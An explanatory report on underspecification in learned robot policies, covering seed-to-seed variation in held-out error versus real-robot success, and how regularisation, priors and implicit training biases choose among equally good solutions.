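# Whether prior knowledge and regularisation reduce underspecification in learned robot policies

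## What does it mean for a robot policy to be underspecified?

A robot policy is a function that maps what a robot senses to the action it takes. In current research it is usually a neural network trained on data. A policy is underspecified when its training procedure could return many policies that perform equally well on test data from the same source as the training data, but act differently in situations those data do not cover. The people training the robot then cannot use test scores to choose among these policies, and the one they get may fail in a new kitchen where another would have worked. Researchers try to narrow the set of possible policies with prior knowledge about the task and with regularisation, which adds a penalty, a source of noise or a constraint to training.

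### How policies learn, and how engineers test them

In behaviour cloning, a person demonstrates a task, often by steering the robot remotely, and the network learns to predict the demonstrator's action from the matching observation. This is ordinary supervised learning, with sensor readings as the input and actions as the correct answers. In reinforcement learning, the robot tries out actions without a demonstrator to copy, a reward signal scores the results, and training raises the policy's expected total reward over a whole attempt.

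Many recent policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs). Kadam and Parsa (2026) explain in *Vision-Language-Action Models* that engineers build a VLA by fine-tuning a vision-language model, a network already trained on images and text from the web, to output robot actions. Its inputs are typically one or more camera images, a written instruction and the positions of the robot's joints. Its output is usually a short sequence of future actions.

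The standard test of a cloned policy is its held-out error, the error of its predictions on demonstrations not used in training. For *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, Cowling (2026) recorded 225 demonstrations of a low-cost arm picking up a green ball, with two red balls as distractors, and dropping it in a basket. Cowling kept 25 of them out of training and measured the average distance between the predicted and demonstrated joint positions. The held-out demonstrations come from the same recording sessions as the training ones and show the same green ball and red distractors, so a policy that goes to the green ball and one that goes to whichever ball is not red could have the same held-out error. Only a test with a ball of another colour, such as blue, would distinguish them.

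A blue ball would be a case of distribution shift, a difference between the situations in the training data and those the robot meets in use. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) illustrates several kinds with a small grid world in which the agent starts from another side, stationary obstacles begin to move, or the field of view shifts by one cell. Common robot benchmarks contain little distribution shift. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) adds controlled shifts to LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated manipulation tasks, because the original test scenes closely resemble the training scenes. These shifts change the conditions of a task but not its goal or criterion for success.

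### The definition

The definition that most later work follows comes from D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. It begins with a function class $\mathcal{F}$, which for a neural network means all the functions the network could compute under some setting of its weights. Training looks for a member of this class with a low risk, that is, a low expected error on the distribution $P$ that supplies the training data:

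$$R_P(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim P}\,[\ell(f(X), Y)]$$

Here $X$ is the input, $Y$ the correct answer and $\ell$ the penalty for a wrong one. In behaviour cloning, $X$ is the observation and $Y$ the demonstrator's action. Many members of $\mathcal{F}$ may come about equally close to the lowest achievable risk. D'Amour and colleagues write $\mathcal{F}^*$ for the set of these near-optimal predictors, which this report calls the solution set. A machine-learning pipeline, meaning the full procedure for training and validating a predictor, is underspecified when it could return many different members of $\mathcal{F}^*$. More held-out testing on data from $P$ does not help to choose among them, because they all have about equally low error on such data.

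D'Amour and colleagues compare underspecification to a system of linear equations with more unknowns than independent equations. The equation $x + y = 10$ has infinitely many solutions, including (5, 5) and (10, 0). Adding $2x + 2y = 20$ does not rule any of them out, because it restates the first equation. Similarly, further demonstrations with the same green ball and the same red distractors add data but do not resolve the ambiguity about colour.

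An example they take from epidemiology shows how much can depend on the choice. Early in an epidemic, infections grow at a rate close to the transmission rate minus the recovery rate. Suppose early case counts grow at a rate of 0.2 a day. A disease with a transmission rate of 0.3 and a recovery rate of 0.1 fits these counts as well as one with rates of 0.7 and 0.5, so the pair of values that a fitting procedure returns can depend on where its search started. Under the standard equations, close to 30% of the population is ill at the peak of the first disease, where recovery takes ten days on average, and under 5% at the peak of the second, where it takes two.

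Neural networks offer many more such choices. *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning* (D'Amour and Heller, 2021) describes fifty image classifiers trained with the same code on the same data. They differed only in the random seed, which sets a network's starting weights and the order in which it receives the examples. All fifty did about equally well on the standard test images. On some tests with blurred, pixelated or otherwise corrupted versions of those images, their accuracy varied by orders of magnitude more than on the standard ones. Robot policies show a similar pattern. Cowling trained four policies on the same 200 demonstrations, and their held-out errors were about 1% apart, but they moved the arm from its rest position in 2, 3, 6 and 10 of ten attempts.

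D'Amour and Heller also define underspecification less formally, as a gap between the requirements practitioners have in mind and those the pipeline enforces. For example, an engineer may want a robot to pick up the ball under any lighting. If every demonstration took place under the same lamp, the training procedure enforces that requirement only for that lamp.

Other researchers describe the same condition in different terms. Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2025), in *Systemizing Multiplicity*, call the collection of equally good models a Rashomon set, and use the term multiplicity when those models differ in some behaviour that matters in context. Restricting the term to differences that matter makes sense for robotics, because nobody needs to choose between two policies that reach the same cup along slightly different paths, even though they are distinct functions.

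### One demonstration, many intentions

Bensch and Hellström, in *On Ambiguity in Robot Learning from Demonstration*, show that a single demonstration can fit several intentions. They imagine a room with balls and cubes in red, blue and green. A teacher who wants the robot to collect balls of any colour steers it to a green ball and makes it grip the ball. This demonstration fits the teacher's intention, but it fits equally well with gripping only green balls, green objects of any shape, or everything in the room.

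Two shapes and three colours make six kinds of object. The teacher could want any non-empty selection of the six, so there are 63 possible intentions. The green ball rules out every selection without green balls, which leaves 32. If the robot can also perceive a third property with four possible values, such as size, the initial number of possible intentions rises from 63 to 16,777,215. Bensch and Hellström define ambiguity as the number of intentions still open, and they attribute it to the robot sensing more than the task requires. A robot without a colour sensor would do the right thing by copying everything it perceived in the demonstration. But a robot that has to learn many tasks needs many sensors, most of which are irrelevant to any one task.

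More demonstrations help less than one might expect, because in their scheme a demonstration can only rule out intentions that conflict with it. If the teacher goes on to grip a red ball and a blue one, that rules out "green balls only", but no number of further balls will rule out "grip everything". They also describe the opposite case, in which the robot can distinguish a hundred colours and the teacher wants it to grip only green balls. Demonstrations of the wanted behaviour then never rule out the other 99 colours.

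A cloned neural network can learn somewhat more from a demonstration than this scheme allows, because the camera images also show what the teacher passed over. But this evidence can mislead. If the teacher in the imagined room passes a red ball on the way to a green one nearer the exit, the network could learn to avoid red balls, which would be wrong here but correct in Cowling's task.

### When the wrong cue wins and when it ties

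A policy that chooses actions by colour when it should use shape relies on a shortcut, a task-irrelevant factor that happened to predict the right action in training. Shape is the task-relevant factor, the property that should determine the action. D'Amour and colleagues distinguish two ways training can produce this failure, and the imagined room illustrates both.

Suppose all the balls in the demonstrations are green, and the gripper hides part of the ball in one image out of twenty, so that its shape is hard to make out but its colour stays visible. Colour then predicts the teacher's action better than shape does. Any procedure that minimises prediction error will favour colour, so every well-trained policy will have the same defect, whatever its random seed. D'Amour and colleagues call this a structural failure, meaning that what training optimises conflicts with what the user wants.

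Now suppose nothing hides the ball and both properties are equally easy to read. A policy that uses shape and a policy that uses colour have the same risk, and both belong to the solution set. Training may return either, or a mixture, and the result can depend on the seed or the order of the data. This failure is due to underspecification, because the training objective doesn't penalise the right policy but doesn't favour it over the alternatives either.

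To fix a structural failure, engineers have to change the data or the objective so that the policy no longer gains by using the wrong cue, for instance by demonstrating with red balls or removing colour from the input. They must also expect the repaired policy to score somewhat worse on the old held-out data, where colour was the better predictor. Fixing an underspecified failure requires a further requirement that separates the tied policies. D'Amour and colleagues point out that such a requirement need not lower held-out performance, because a policy that satisfies it already belongs to the solution set. A mild preference for shape would be enough to break a tie, but engineers would have to strengthen it to override a cue that predicts better.

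These failures can be hard to tell apart. A stress test changes one chosen factor to see which cue a policy relies on. If policies trained from different seeds disagree under the test, training did not determine how they respond to that factor. If they all fail in the same way, the cause may be structural, but the training procedure may also have a built-in bias towards one of several equally good cues. The distinction is also a matter of degree, because "equally good" means equal within some tolerance, and a few dozen held-out demonstrations cannot reveal a small advantage of one cue over another.

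### Why robots are especially exposed

The first reason is the amount of data. Kadam and Parsa note that robot learning has historically used datasets several orders of magnitude smaller than those behind language and vision-language models. ACT, a 2023 method that many later systems build on, learned fine two-handed skills from 50 demonstrations. In fifty demonstrations from one laboratory, the table, the lamp, the camera position and the colour of the objects stay almost constant, so the data cannot determine the influence of any of them. The largest projects use far more data, such as the roughly 10,000 hours of robot data for the VLA π0, but volume alone does not solve the problem. Kadam and Parsa report that diversity of data mattered more than quantity for RT-1, an earlier policy trained on about 130,000 real episodes. This is consistent with the algebra, where repeating an equation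 does not narrow the set of solutions.

At each moment, a robot also receives several camera images, its joint positions and an instruction. Many parts of this input correlate with the demonstrator's action without causing it. The literature calls it causal confusion when an imitator relies on such a part.

The third reason is that a robot's actions affect its later inputs, whereas an image classifier's prediction does not alter the next picture. Each action moves the arm and changes the scene that the policy sees next. Cowling describes how training scores a policy on single steps along the demonstrator's path, while the robot has to follow its own path, on which small errors compound. Two policies with the same held-out error may differ by a few millimetres at the start of a reach, and a second later their cameras show different views. If no demonstration contains those views, the data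 no longer constrain what either policy does. A robot can therefore cause distribution shift through its own actions, even when nothing else in the room has changed.

### Priors, regularisation and inductive bias

When several policies fit the data equally well, something other than the data determines which one training produces. A prior is anything that favours some solutions over others before anyone looks at the data. It may be a belief about the task, such as that colour rarely matters for gripping, or a fact of geometry that engineers build into the network. Regularisation imposes a prior during training through a constraint, added noise or a penalty, commonly on large weights. Inductive bias is a training procedure's overall tendency to favour some solutions over others that fit equally well, whether or not anyone intended it. The network's design and the method that adjusts its weights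 both contribute to this bias.

Training always involves some inductive bias, because it returns a single policy. Ganesh and colleagues sort the choices behind a model by how much the developer knew when making them. A regulariser added for a known effect is intentional, a default setting copied without checking is conventional, and a random seed is arbitrary. Most real choices mix the three. A weight penalty on a robot policy can easily be conventional if the engineer copied it from image recognition without asking which cues it favours.

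Bensch and Hellström consider how a designer could deliberately narrow the choice, either by restricting the intentions the robot may consider or by making it prefer simple hypotheses to complicated ones. They also propose prior probabilities for properties such as type and colour as a next step. In their room, if each rule may only name one value of a property or ignore that property, 12 rules remain instead of 63, and the demonstration with the green ball reduces them to four. If every rule must name one shape and one colour, that demonstration alone leaves only one rule, which is to grip green balls. That rule is wrong for this teacher, who wanted balls of every colour, but the same restriction would have given the correct rule for a teacher who wanted only green ones.

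Any method for reducing underspecification therefore has to make the solution both correct and unique, at least in the behaviour that matters. Retraining with several seeds and comparing the results gives evidence about uniqueness. Whether the remaining policy is the one that people wanted depends on facts about the task that are missing from the training data and have to come from another source.

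## Do equally good robot policies behave differently on the robot?

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour et al.) describes a test for whether a training procedure is underspecified. Researchers train several predictors with the same data and network design, varying only something arbitrary such as the random seed, and confirm that the predictors perform about equally well on held-out data. They then compare the predictors on stress tests. Results that vary between seeds are a sign of underspecification, while a similar decline across all seeds is not.

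Running a policy on a robot is already a kind of stress test, because the policy must handle situations that its own actions produce. The results are also noisy. A robot arm can drop a ball that it picked up without trouble a minute earlier, whereas a classifier normally gives the same answer each time it receives the same image. Cowling (2026), in *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, measured this noise by testing the same trained policy twice, with ten attempts per test and the balls in the same places. Across twelve such pairs of tests, the two scores differed by two successes out of ten on average. The outcome changed at 40 of the 120 ball placements, compared with the 44 expected from independent draws. Cowling estimates that two policies with ten attempts each must differ by about six successes before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

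### Four kinds of policy on one low-cost arm

Cowling's green-ball experiments apply the test to a physical robot, using four kinds of policy. ACT predicts a block of upcoming actions, and Diffusion Policy refines random numbers step by step into a sequence of actions. Both learn from scratch, except for an image encoder pretrained on ordinary photographs. SmolVLA, a compact VLA, and the larger π0.5 had already been trained on data from other robots. Cowling trained each kind on 12, 25, 50, 100 and 200 demonstrations, with each smaller set contained in the larger ones, and used several seeds in most cases. SmolVLA and π0.5 start from their pretrained weights, so their seeds affect only the order of the examples and the random noise used in training.

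Cowling then scored 82 checkpoints (saved copies of a network's weights) on the 25 held-out demonstrations and compared the scores with the results of 930 rollouts (attempts on the robot). Each rollout lasted at most 30 seconds.

The clearest case of seeds that perform equally well on held-out data but behave differently on the robot is SmolVLA trained on 200 demonstrations. Its four seeds had nearly equal held-out errors, but in ten rollouts each, the arm started moving in 2, 3, 6 and 10, and completed the task in 1, 3, 4 and 7 respectively. The difference lies almost entirely in whether the arm starts. Cowling calculates that equally good seeds would differ this much in starting about once in a thousand such tests (p = 0.001). Among the rollouts in which the arm did move, the seeds' success rates were compatible with equal skill (p = 0.75). The seeds trained on 50 demonstrations also differed,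 with one succeeding in nine of ten rollouts and two others in three each.

With 100 demonstrations, the two Diffusion Policy seeds differed in how often they recovered from a missed grasp. One seed succeeded in 6 of 10 rollouts and the other in none, and the second scored zero again when Cowling repeated the test. Both usually missed the ball on their first grasp, but the better seed recovered and reached it in 7 of 10 rollouts, while the other did so in 2 of 20. Careful demonstrations presumably contain few missed grasps, so they would do little to constrain what a policy does after one. With 200 demonstrations, however, the other seed did better, but its successes fell from 7 to 2 when it was tested again six days later, so some of this variation comes from the tests.

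The other two policies, ACT and π0.5, showed no detectable differences between seeds on the robot. ACT's differences were consistent with chance (p = 0.11), even though its held-out errors varied by 4 to 7%, more than SmolVLA's. The π0.5 models did not differ significantly at any dataset size. With only ten rollouts per model, differences smaller than SmolVLA's could have gone unnoticed.

Cowling also asked whether held-out error predicts which checkpoint will succeed. The table gives rank correlations, where −1 means lower error always went with higher success and 0 means no relation. The last column compares only checkpoints trained on the same number of demonstrations.

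| Policy | Checkpoints | All dataset sizes | Expected from the amount of data alone | Equal data only (p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 20 | −0.88 | −0.89 | +0.28 (0.82) |
| π0.5 | 15 | −0.55 | −0.50 | −0.22 (0.85) |
| SmolVLA | 20 | −0.68 | −0.62 | −0.08 (0.69) |
| Diffusion Policy, trimmed recordings | 10 | −0.48 | −0.48 | +0.11 (0.75) |
| Diffusion Policy, original recordings | 10 | −0.23 | −0.34 | −0.16 (1.00) |

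Across all dataset sizes, held-out error predicts success only about as well as the number of demonstrations does. Among checkpoints trained on equal amounts of data, held-out error shows no relation to success. Scores from ten rollouts are too coarse to rule out a weak relation, but they give an engineer no reason to pick the seed with the lowest error.

### A tie between policies or a gap in the test data

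Diffusion Policy trained on the original recordings had the lowest held-out error of any policy line in the study, but it succeeded in only 3 of 110 rollouts. In 106 of the 110, the arm never started. Because no seed found a good solution, this uniform failure is not evidence of a tie between good and bad solutions.

The cause was the idle opening of the demonstrations, a median of 2.8 seconds in which the operator has not yet moved and the correct action is to hold still. A policy that never moves scores well on those frames. No held-out frame penalises it for waiting too long, because the demonstrator always moved eventually. When Cowling cut the idle opening from the training data, four matched Diffusion Policy configurations went from 2 successes in 40 rollouts to 34 in 70. Their held-out errors, measured on similarly trimmed demonstrations, looked slightly worse.

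The comparison between policy types is also flawed because Cowling measured error over the actions a robot executes before predicting again. That is 24 steps for Diffusion Policy and 100 for ACT, and errors grow the further ahead a policy predicts. SmolVLA and π0.5 are a fairer comparison because both execute 50 steps. At 200 demonstrations, their held-out errors were 4.98 and 5.11, but their success rates were 38% and 73%. Among rollouts in which the arm started, the success rates were 71% and 73%.

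SmolVLA's seeds tie on the held-out demonstrations, which include no arm that has waited too long and so cannot distinguish a seed that freezes from one that starts. The training recordings also lack such cases, so the seeds can differ in how they handle them. Cowling proposes testing for freezing by giving each policy the opening frames of a demonstration and checking whether its predicted actions would move the arm within a second. If that worked, an engineer could discard the seeds that freeze without using the robot. The training procedure would still be underspecified, because the next seed might freeze.

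This evidence comes from one task, one arm and one laboratory, in preprints by a single author at a company, fysical.ai. A success rate from ten rollouts has a 95% interval of about 25 percentage points either way. Across all five dataset sizes, the evidence that SmolVLA's seeds differ in success is modest (p = 0.04), and Cowling did not correct for the number of tests. The evidence that they differ in how often they start when trained on 200 demonstrations is stronger. Its p-value would stay below 0.05 even if multiplied by twenty, the number of policy and dataset combinations in the seed comparison. But Cowling did not repeat the tests of SmolVLA's seeds, so a change in the room between blocks of rollouts may have contributed. Lighting is an unlikely cause, since five SmolVLA checkpoints started in 36 of 50 rollouts in bright light and 32 of 50 in dim light. The difference between the seeds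 is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

### What other studies of seeds found

Elsewhere, success rates usually differ little between seeds, with occasional large exceptions. *WorldToken* (2026) trained two seeds for each of 25 configurations of an imitation policy. The two seeds' held-out errors never differed by more than 2.26% of their average. The median difference in success rate was 1.74%, but the largest was 24.78%. Three evaluations of the same checkpoint had a median spread of 3.40% and a maximum of 14.24%, so most of the differences between seeds are too small to interpret. Only the few largest suggest that policies with similar held-out error differed in success rate.

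Two other studies found stable results across seeds. *HIVE-Bench* (2026) compared four pretrained image encoders on twelve simulated kitchen tasks and repeated the training with three seeds. The encoders ranked in the same order with every seed, and the standard deviation between seeds ranged from 0.18 to 1.74 percentage points. In *Reverse to Advance* (2026), three seeds reached final success rates of 82.5 to 92.5% on the most variable of four simulated tasks and were within 2.5 points of one another on the other three. These figures are evidence that changing the seed does not routinely ruin a policy. They are less informative about underspecification, because neither comparison includes a stress test, and an average over many tasks can stay the same while different seeds fail at different tasks.

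Reinforcement learning gives seeds another opportunity to diverge, because the robot can discover its own way of doing a task. *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which trains policies in simulation and moves them to a real arm, reports that some seeds learned to insert a peg by dropping it above the hole and grasping it again at a better angle. This worked in the simulator, but it needs precise timing and often failed on the real gripper. The paper therefore describes training several seeds, adding random noise to their actions in simulation and keeping the one that succeeds most often. It reports that this score correlates well with performance on the real robot, but gives no figures for individual seeds. The selection rule adds a requirement that the policy tolerate small errors in its own movements, which the original training did not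 enforce.

### When equal error is only an equal average

Engineers also have to choose among the checkpoints that a single training run produces. Robotics researchers have known for some years that validation loss, the training objective computed on held-out demonstrations, is a poor guide to this choice. As Cowling recounts, the 2021 robomimic study by Mandlekar and colleagues found that the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss could perform 50 to 100% worse than the best one. Checkpoints from one run differ in how long they have trained, so comparing them tests underspecification less cleanly than comparing seeds. The comparison still helps explain how policies with similar errors can behave so differently.

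Kim, Nah and Lee (2026), in *RACE*, ran 1,800 rollouts on a real arm, 30 for each of ten checkpoints on three tasks with each of two policies. For Diffusion Policy, ranking the checkpoints by validation loss put them roughly in reverse order of success. For π0.5, validation loss was moderately informative about success. *VLA Adaptation with Real and Simulated Data* (2026) reports an extreme case for a chess-playing robot, in simulated training on 100 demonstrations. Validation loss was lowest after about 2,000 updates, when the policy never succeeded. By the end of training, the loss had more than doubled and success had risen to 10%.

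The loss is part of the problem. Policies such as Diffusion Policy and SmolVLA learn by repairing deliberately corrupted demonstrations, and their loss averages the quality of the repair over every level of corruption. Cowling found that this loss rose two- to fivefold during training, while the error of the policies' final actions stayed level or fell by up to 29%. Comparing the final actions removes this distortion but still treats every moment of a task as equally important.

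Kim and colleagues showed the effect of that averaging with a single trained policy on a simulated task, putting a lid on a box. They added either slight noise to its actions throughout the task or stronger noise only while the robot was aligning the lid. The average error changed by almost the same amount, 2.46% and 2.47%, but success fell by 4 percentage points with the slight noise and by 40 with the stronger noise.

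This suggests weighting the held-out error towards the moments that decide the outcome. *Critical Interval MSE* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used a vision-language model to mark the parts of each demonstration that involve contact, grasping or fine alignment, and computed the error only there, allowing for some differences in timing. Over 27 simulated checkpoints, the rank correlation between error and success strengthened from −0.61 to −0.87. For five models that differed only in the amount of training data, ordinary error ranked them almost backwards (a correlation of +0.90), while the new measure gave a correlation of −0.70.

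Some policies therefore appear tied only because ordinary error averages over long stretches of free movement, even though the held-out demonstrations contain enough information to separate them. Researchers should rule out this explanation before concluding that a training procedure is underspecified. The refinement would probably not have separated SmolVLA's seeds, however, because leaving the rest position involves neither contact nor fine alignment.

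### Identical behaviour and disagreement

Rollouts can only estimate how similarly two policies behave, but in a small simulated world researchers can check exactly. In *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025) used behaviour cloning to train 100 policies for a simulated taxi that must collect and deliver passengers without running out of fuel. All the policies learned from the same optimal driver and differed only in their random seeds. The researchers then used a model checker, a program that works through every situation a policy can reach and computes the probability of each outcome. When the task was to complete five jobs, 82 of the policies behaved identically and always finished. The other 18 fell into nine further groups, and the policies in some of those groups never completed the five jobs.

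The 82 policies nevertheless relied on their inputs to different degrees. Gross and colleagues measured how strongly a small change in each of the ten inputs affected a policy's output. In some policies, the remaining fuel ranked second and the taxi's horizontal position third, while in others the order was reversed. The researchers use the term "Rashomon effect" for policies that behave identically but work differently internally. This definition is stricter than that of a Rashomon set, which requires only equal performance.

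The researchers tested whether the internal differences mattered by giving five of the policies that behaved identically in training more jobs than they had been trained on. With six jobs, the policies' probabilities of finishing ranged from 0.5 to 1. With seven, two policies never finished, one always did, and the other two had probabilities of 0.176 and 0.94. With eight, four policies never finished and the fifth had a probability of 0.23. Even a perfect check of behaviour under the training conditions had not shown which policy would handle more jobs best. The experiment does not establish that the input rankings caused these differences, and a taxi on a grid is far simpler than a robot arm with cameras.

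One response to such a tie is to combine several policies in an ensemble. When the five taxi policies chose each action by majority vote, the ensemble always completed six and seven jobs, while the members' average probabilities of doing so were 0.875 and 0.423. At eight jobs the ensemble always failed, which was slightly worse than the members' average of 0.046. Gross and colleagues also considered a permissive policy, which allows any action that at least one member would choose. Model checking showed that some sequence of choices among the allowed actions always completed the task, even with ten jobs, where every member failed. This is a best case, and finding it requires a full model of the environment, but it means that the members' proposals still included the right action.

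Voting is harder for a robot arm, because its actions are continuous. If one policy passes an obstacle on the left and another on the right, their average may run straight into it. An engineer can still use disagreement as a warning by giving the same observation to policies trained from different seeds and comparing their proposed actions. A wide spread suggests that the training data did not determine what to do there. Some of these warnings will be false, since both routes round the obstacle may be fine. Policies can also agree on the wrong action. For example, in an ensemble of the Diffusion Policy models that Cowling trained on the original recordings, the outputs would almost always have agreed, leaving the arm where it was.

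## What does regularisation do when several solutions fit equally well?

Regularisation can make every seed of a training procedure return the same policy. Whether that policy is also the right one is easiest to see in a case small enough to solve by hand. Suppose a robot learns to reach for a cup, and in every demonstration the cup stood on a saucer. The cup's position $c$ and the saucer's position $s$, measured in centimetres along the table, were therefore always the same number. The policy moves the hand to a weighted sum of the two:

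$$a = w_1 c + w_2 s$$

The demonstrator always moved the hand to the cup, so $a$ should equal $c$. Since $c = s$, every pair of weights that adds up to 1 reproduces the demonstrations perfectly. The pair (1, 0) follows the cup, (0, 1) follows the saucer, and (0.5, 0.5) aims halfway between them. Held-out demonstrations cannot distinguish between these policies, because the cup is on its saucer in those demonstrations too. If someone moves the saucer 10 cm away from the cup, the hand misses the cup by $10w_2$ cm.

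### Choosing the smallest weights

The most common regulariser adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights. Statisticians call the result ridge regression, and engineers who train neural networks usually call the penalty weight decay. If the penalty is weak, minimising the training error still keeps $w_1 + w_2$ almost exactly at 1, and the penalty only affects which of the pairs that fit is selected. Of these pairs, (0.5, 0.5) has the lowest sum of squares, 0.5, compared with 1 for (1, 0). The solution is now unique, but with these weights the hand misses the cup by 5 cm.

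The result also depends on units. Suppose the vision software reports the saucer's position in half-centimetres, so that the policy receives $2s$ instead of $s$. A perfect fit now requires $w_1 + 2w_2 = 1$, and the smallest weights that achieve it are (0.2, 0.4). Moving the saucer 10 cm changes its reading by 20, so the hand misses by 8 cm. An input with larger numbers needs a smaller weight to have the same effect, so relying on it incurs a smaller penalty. Engineers often rescale inputs to a common spread before applying a penalty. This removes the dependence on units and brings back the 5 cm miss, because rescaling amounts to assuming that the cup and the saucer are equally likely to matter.

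An engineer who knows that the saucer is irrelevant can do much better. With both positions in centimetres, penalising $w_2^2$ 99 times as heavily as $w_1^2$ gives the weights (0.99, 0.01) and a miss of 0.1 cm. The improvement comes entirely from the engineer's knowledge, since the same penalty on the wrong weight would fit the demonstrations just as well and miss by 9.9 cm. Epidemiologists use outside knowledge in a similar way when different pairs of transmission and recovery rates fit early case counts equally well. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* explains that they draw on data about the course of infection in patients and about how often people meet.

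A single noiseless demonstration with the saucer moved would determine the weights without any penalty. If the cup is at 20, the saucer is at 30 and the hand goes to 20, then $20w_1 + 30w_2 = 20$. Together with $w_1 + w_2 = 1$, this leaves only (1, 0). On that demonstration, a policy whose weights add up to 1 has a squared error of $100w_2^2$, so the new data act much like the engineer's penalty of $99w_2^2$, but nobody has to know the answer beforehand. If the demonstrator had followed the saucer instead, the same scene would have penalised $w_1$. Real demonstrations are noisy, and if the demonstrator's hand varies by about 1 cm, one such demonstration determines $w_2$ only to within about 0.1, which still allows a miss of about 1 cm.

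Ties of this kind also occur in real data. People inherit many genetic variants together in clusters, so a model that predicts a trait from genes can use any one variant from each cluster. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 linear models of pressure inside the eye that differed only in which variant represented each cluster. The models did about equally well on a mostly British group similar to the training data, but their errors varied far more on people outside that group. A model's performance on the first group barely predicted its performance on the second (rank correlation 0.135). A standard rule for choosing the variants did slightly better than random choice on the first group and no better on the second.

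### The penalty as a prior

A squared penalty has an exact interpretation in Bayesian statistics, which describes beliefs about unknown quantities as probabilities and updates them with data. Suppose that, before seeing any demonstrations, someone believes that each weight comes from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $\tau$. Suppose also that the demonstrator's hand varies with standard deviation $\sigma$. The most probable weights after $n$ demonstrations are the ones that minimise

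$$\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(a_i - w_1c_i - w_2s_i)^2 + \frac{1}{2\tau^2}(w_1^2 + w_2^2)$$

The first term is the training error and the second is the ridge penalty. Zou and Hastie (2005), in *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net*, note this correspondence and a similar one between the L1 penalty, which adds up the absolute values of the weights, and a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero. In these terms, the even split between cup and saucer comes from a prior that gives both weights the same distribution, without favouring either object.

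The demonstrations provide information about the sum of the weights but not their difference, which has no effect on the hand while $c = s$. The posterior (the updated belief) for the difference therefore stays identical to the prior, however many such demonstrations the robot sees. With $\tau = 1$ and precise demonstrations, $w_2$ has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of about 0.7. When the saucer moves 10 cm, the predicted shift of the hand has a mean of 5 cm and a standard deviation of about 7 cm. A policy drawn at random from this posterior has only about a 9% chance of putting the hand within 1 cm of the cup. The wide spread at least shows the engineer that the data did not determine the answer, whereas ordinary training returns only one pair of weights and no sign of this uncertainty.

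*Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) proves a version of this result for the first layer of a neural network. If all the training inputs satisfy a linear relation, such as $c - s = 0$ here, the matching combination of weights keeps its prior distribution, and the most probable solution sets that combination to zero. The paper's main example is images of handwritten digits whose corner pixels are always black. The most probable solution gives those pixels zero weight, so noise that appears there later has no effect. Averaging over the whole posterior gives them random weights, so the noise affects the predictions. On heavily pixelated photographs, a network averaged in this way was 44% accurate, compared with 69% for the single most probable network, although the average had been over five percentage points better on clean images.

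Setting the undetermined combination to zero works for the digits because the corners don't help identify the digit. In the cup example, the undetermined combination is $w_1 - w_2$, and setting it to zero gives the saucer as much influence as the cup. Izmailov and colleagues also propose a prior with very little variance in directions where the training inputs do not vary, which made their Bayesian networks considerably more robust to noise. Applied to the cup, this prior would reduce the standard deviation from 7 cm to almost nothing but leave the mean at 5 cm, so the robot would still miss despite its high confidence.

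### What training favours without a penalty

Even without a penalty, training favours some solutions over others. Gradient descent, the usual way to train a network, repeatedly adjusts each weight in proportion to the error and to that weight's input. Because the cup and saucer inputs are equal in every demonstration, both weights always change by the same amount, and the difference between them never changes. Training from (0, 0) therefore ends at (0.5, 0.5), just as with a weak ridge penalty. *Direction Matters* (2020) states that, for linear models in general, gradient descent ends at the perfect fit closest to its starting point. Researchers call this kind of unstated preference in a training method an implicit bias.

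The starting weights usually depend on the random seed. From (0.5, −0.5), training ends at (1, 0) and the hand reaches the cup, while from (−0.5, 0.5) it ends at (0, 1) and the hand goes to the saucer. If the starting weights come from a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, the trained policies have the same spread as the posterior, with a mean miss of 5 cm and a standard deviation of about 7 cm. In this example, the disagreement between seeds therefore measures exactly how much the demonstrations left undetermined. But starting weights are often much smaller. With a standard deviation of 0.1, the misses differ by only about 0.7 cm, and weight decay gradually removes even that difference. An engineer who trained several seeds this way would see the policies agree and might wrongly conclude that the data had determined the policy.

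Step sizes also affect which solution training reaches. *Robust Recovery via Implicit Bias of Discrepant Learning Rates for Double Over-parameterization* (2020) shows that training the weights at different rates leads to the smallest solution under a weighted penalty. If $w_1$ moves 99 times as fast as $w_2$, training from zero ends at (0.99, 0.01) without any explicit penalty. Engineers rarely choose step sizes for this effect. Adam, a popular variant of gradient descent, rescales each weight's steps by the typical size of its gradients. With Adam and the saucer in half-centimetres, both weights grow equally to one third, and the hand misses by 6.7 cm instead of 8.

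Early stopping ends training before the error reaches its minimum. *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares* (Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani, 2018) compares it with ridge regression, matching a training time $t$ to a penalty strength of $1/t$, and proves that the risk of early stopping is at most 1.69 times that of ridge. In the cup example, stopping early might give (0.4, 0.4). The hand would then fall short even with the saucer in place, and would still follow both objects equally. Early stopping limits how closely the policy fits what the data determine, and has no effect on the difference between the weights.

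An L1 penalty leaves many solutions tied here, because every split of 1 into two non-negative weights has the same total, so every miss between 0 and 10 cm is possible. Zou and Hastie prove that such ties occur for any pair of identical inputs. Breheny, in lecture notes for a University of Iowa statistics course, adds that a common algorithm for such problems can give different answers when the inputs are listed in a different order. If the algorithm starts from zero, the final policy follows whichever object's weight is adjusted first, the cup's or the saucer's. Zou and Hastie's elastic net adds a squared penalty to restore uniqueness, which gives the cup and saucer equal weights again. Equal weights suit their example of gene selection, where researchers want to find every gene in a related group, but not a robot that should ignore one of the two objects.

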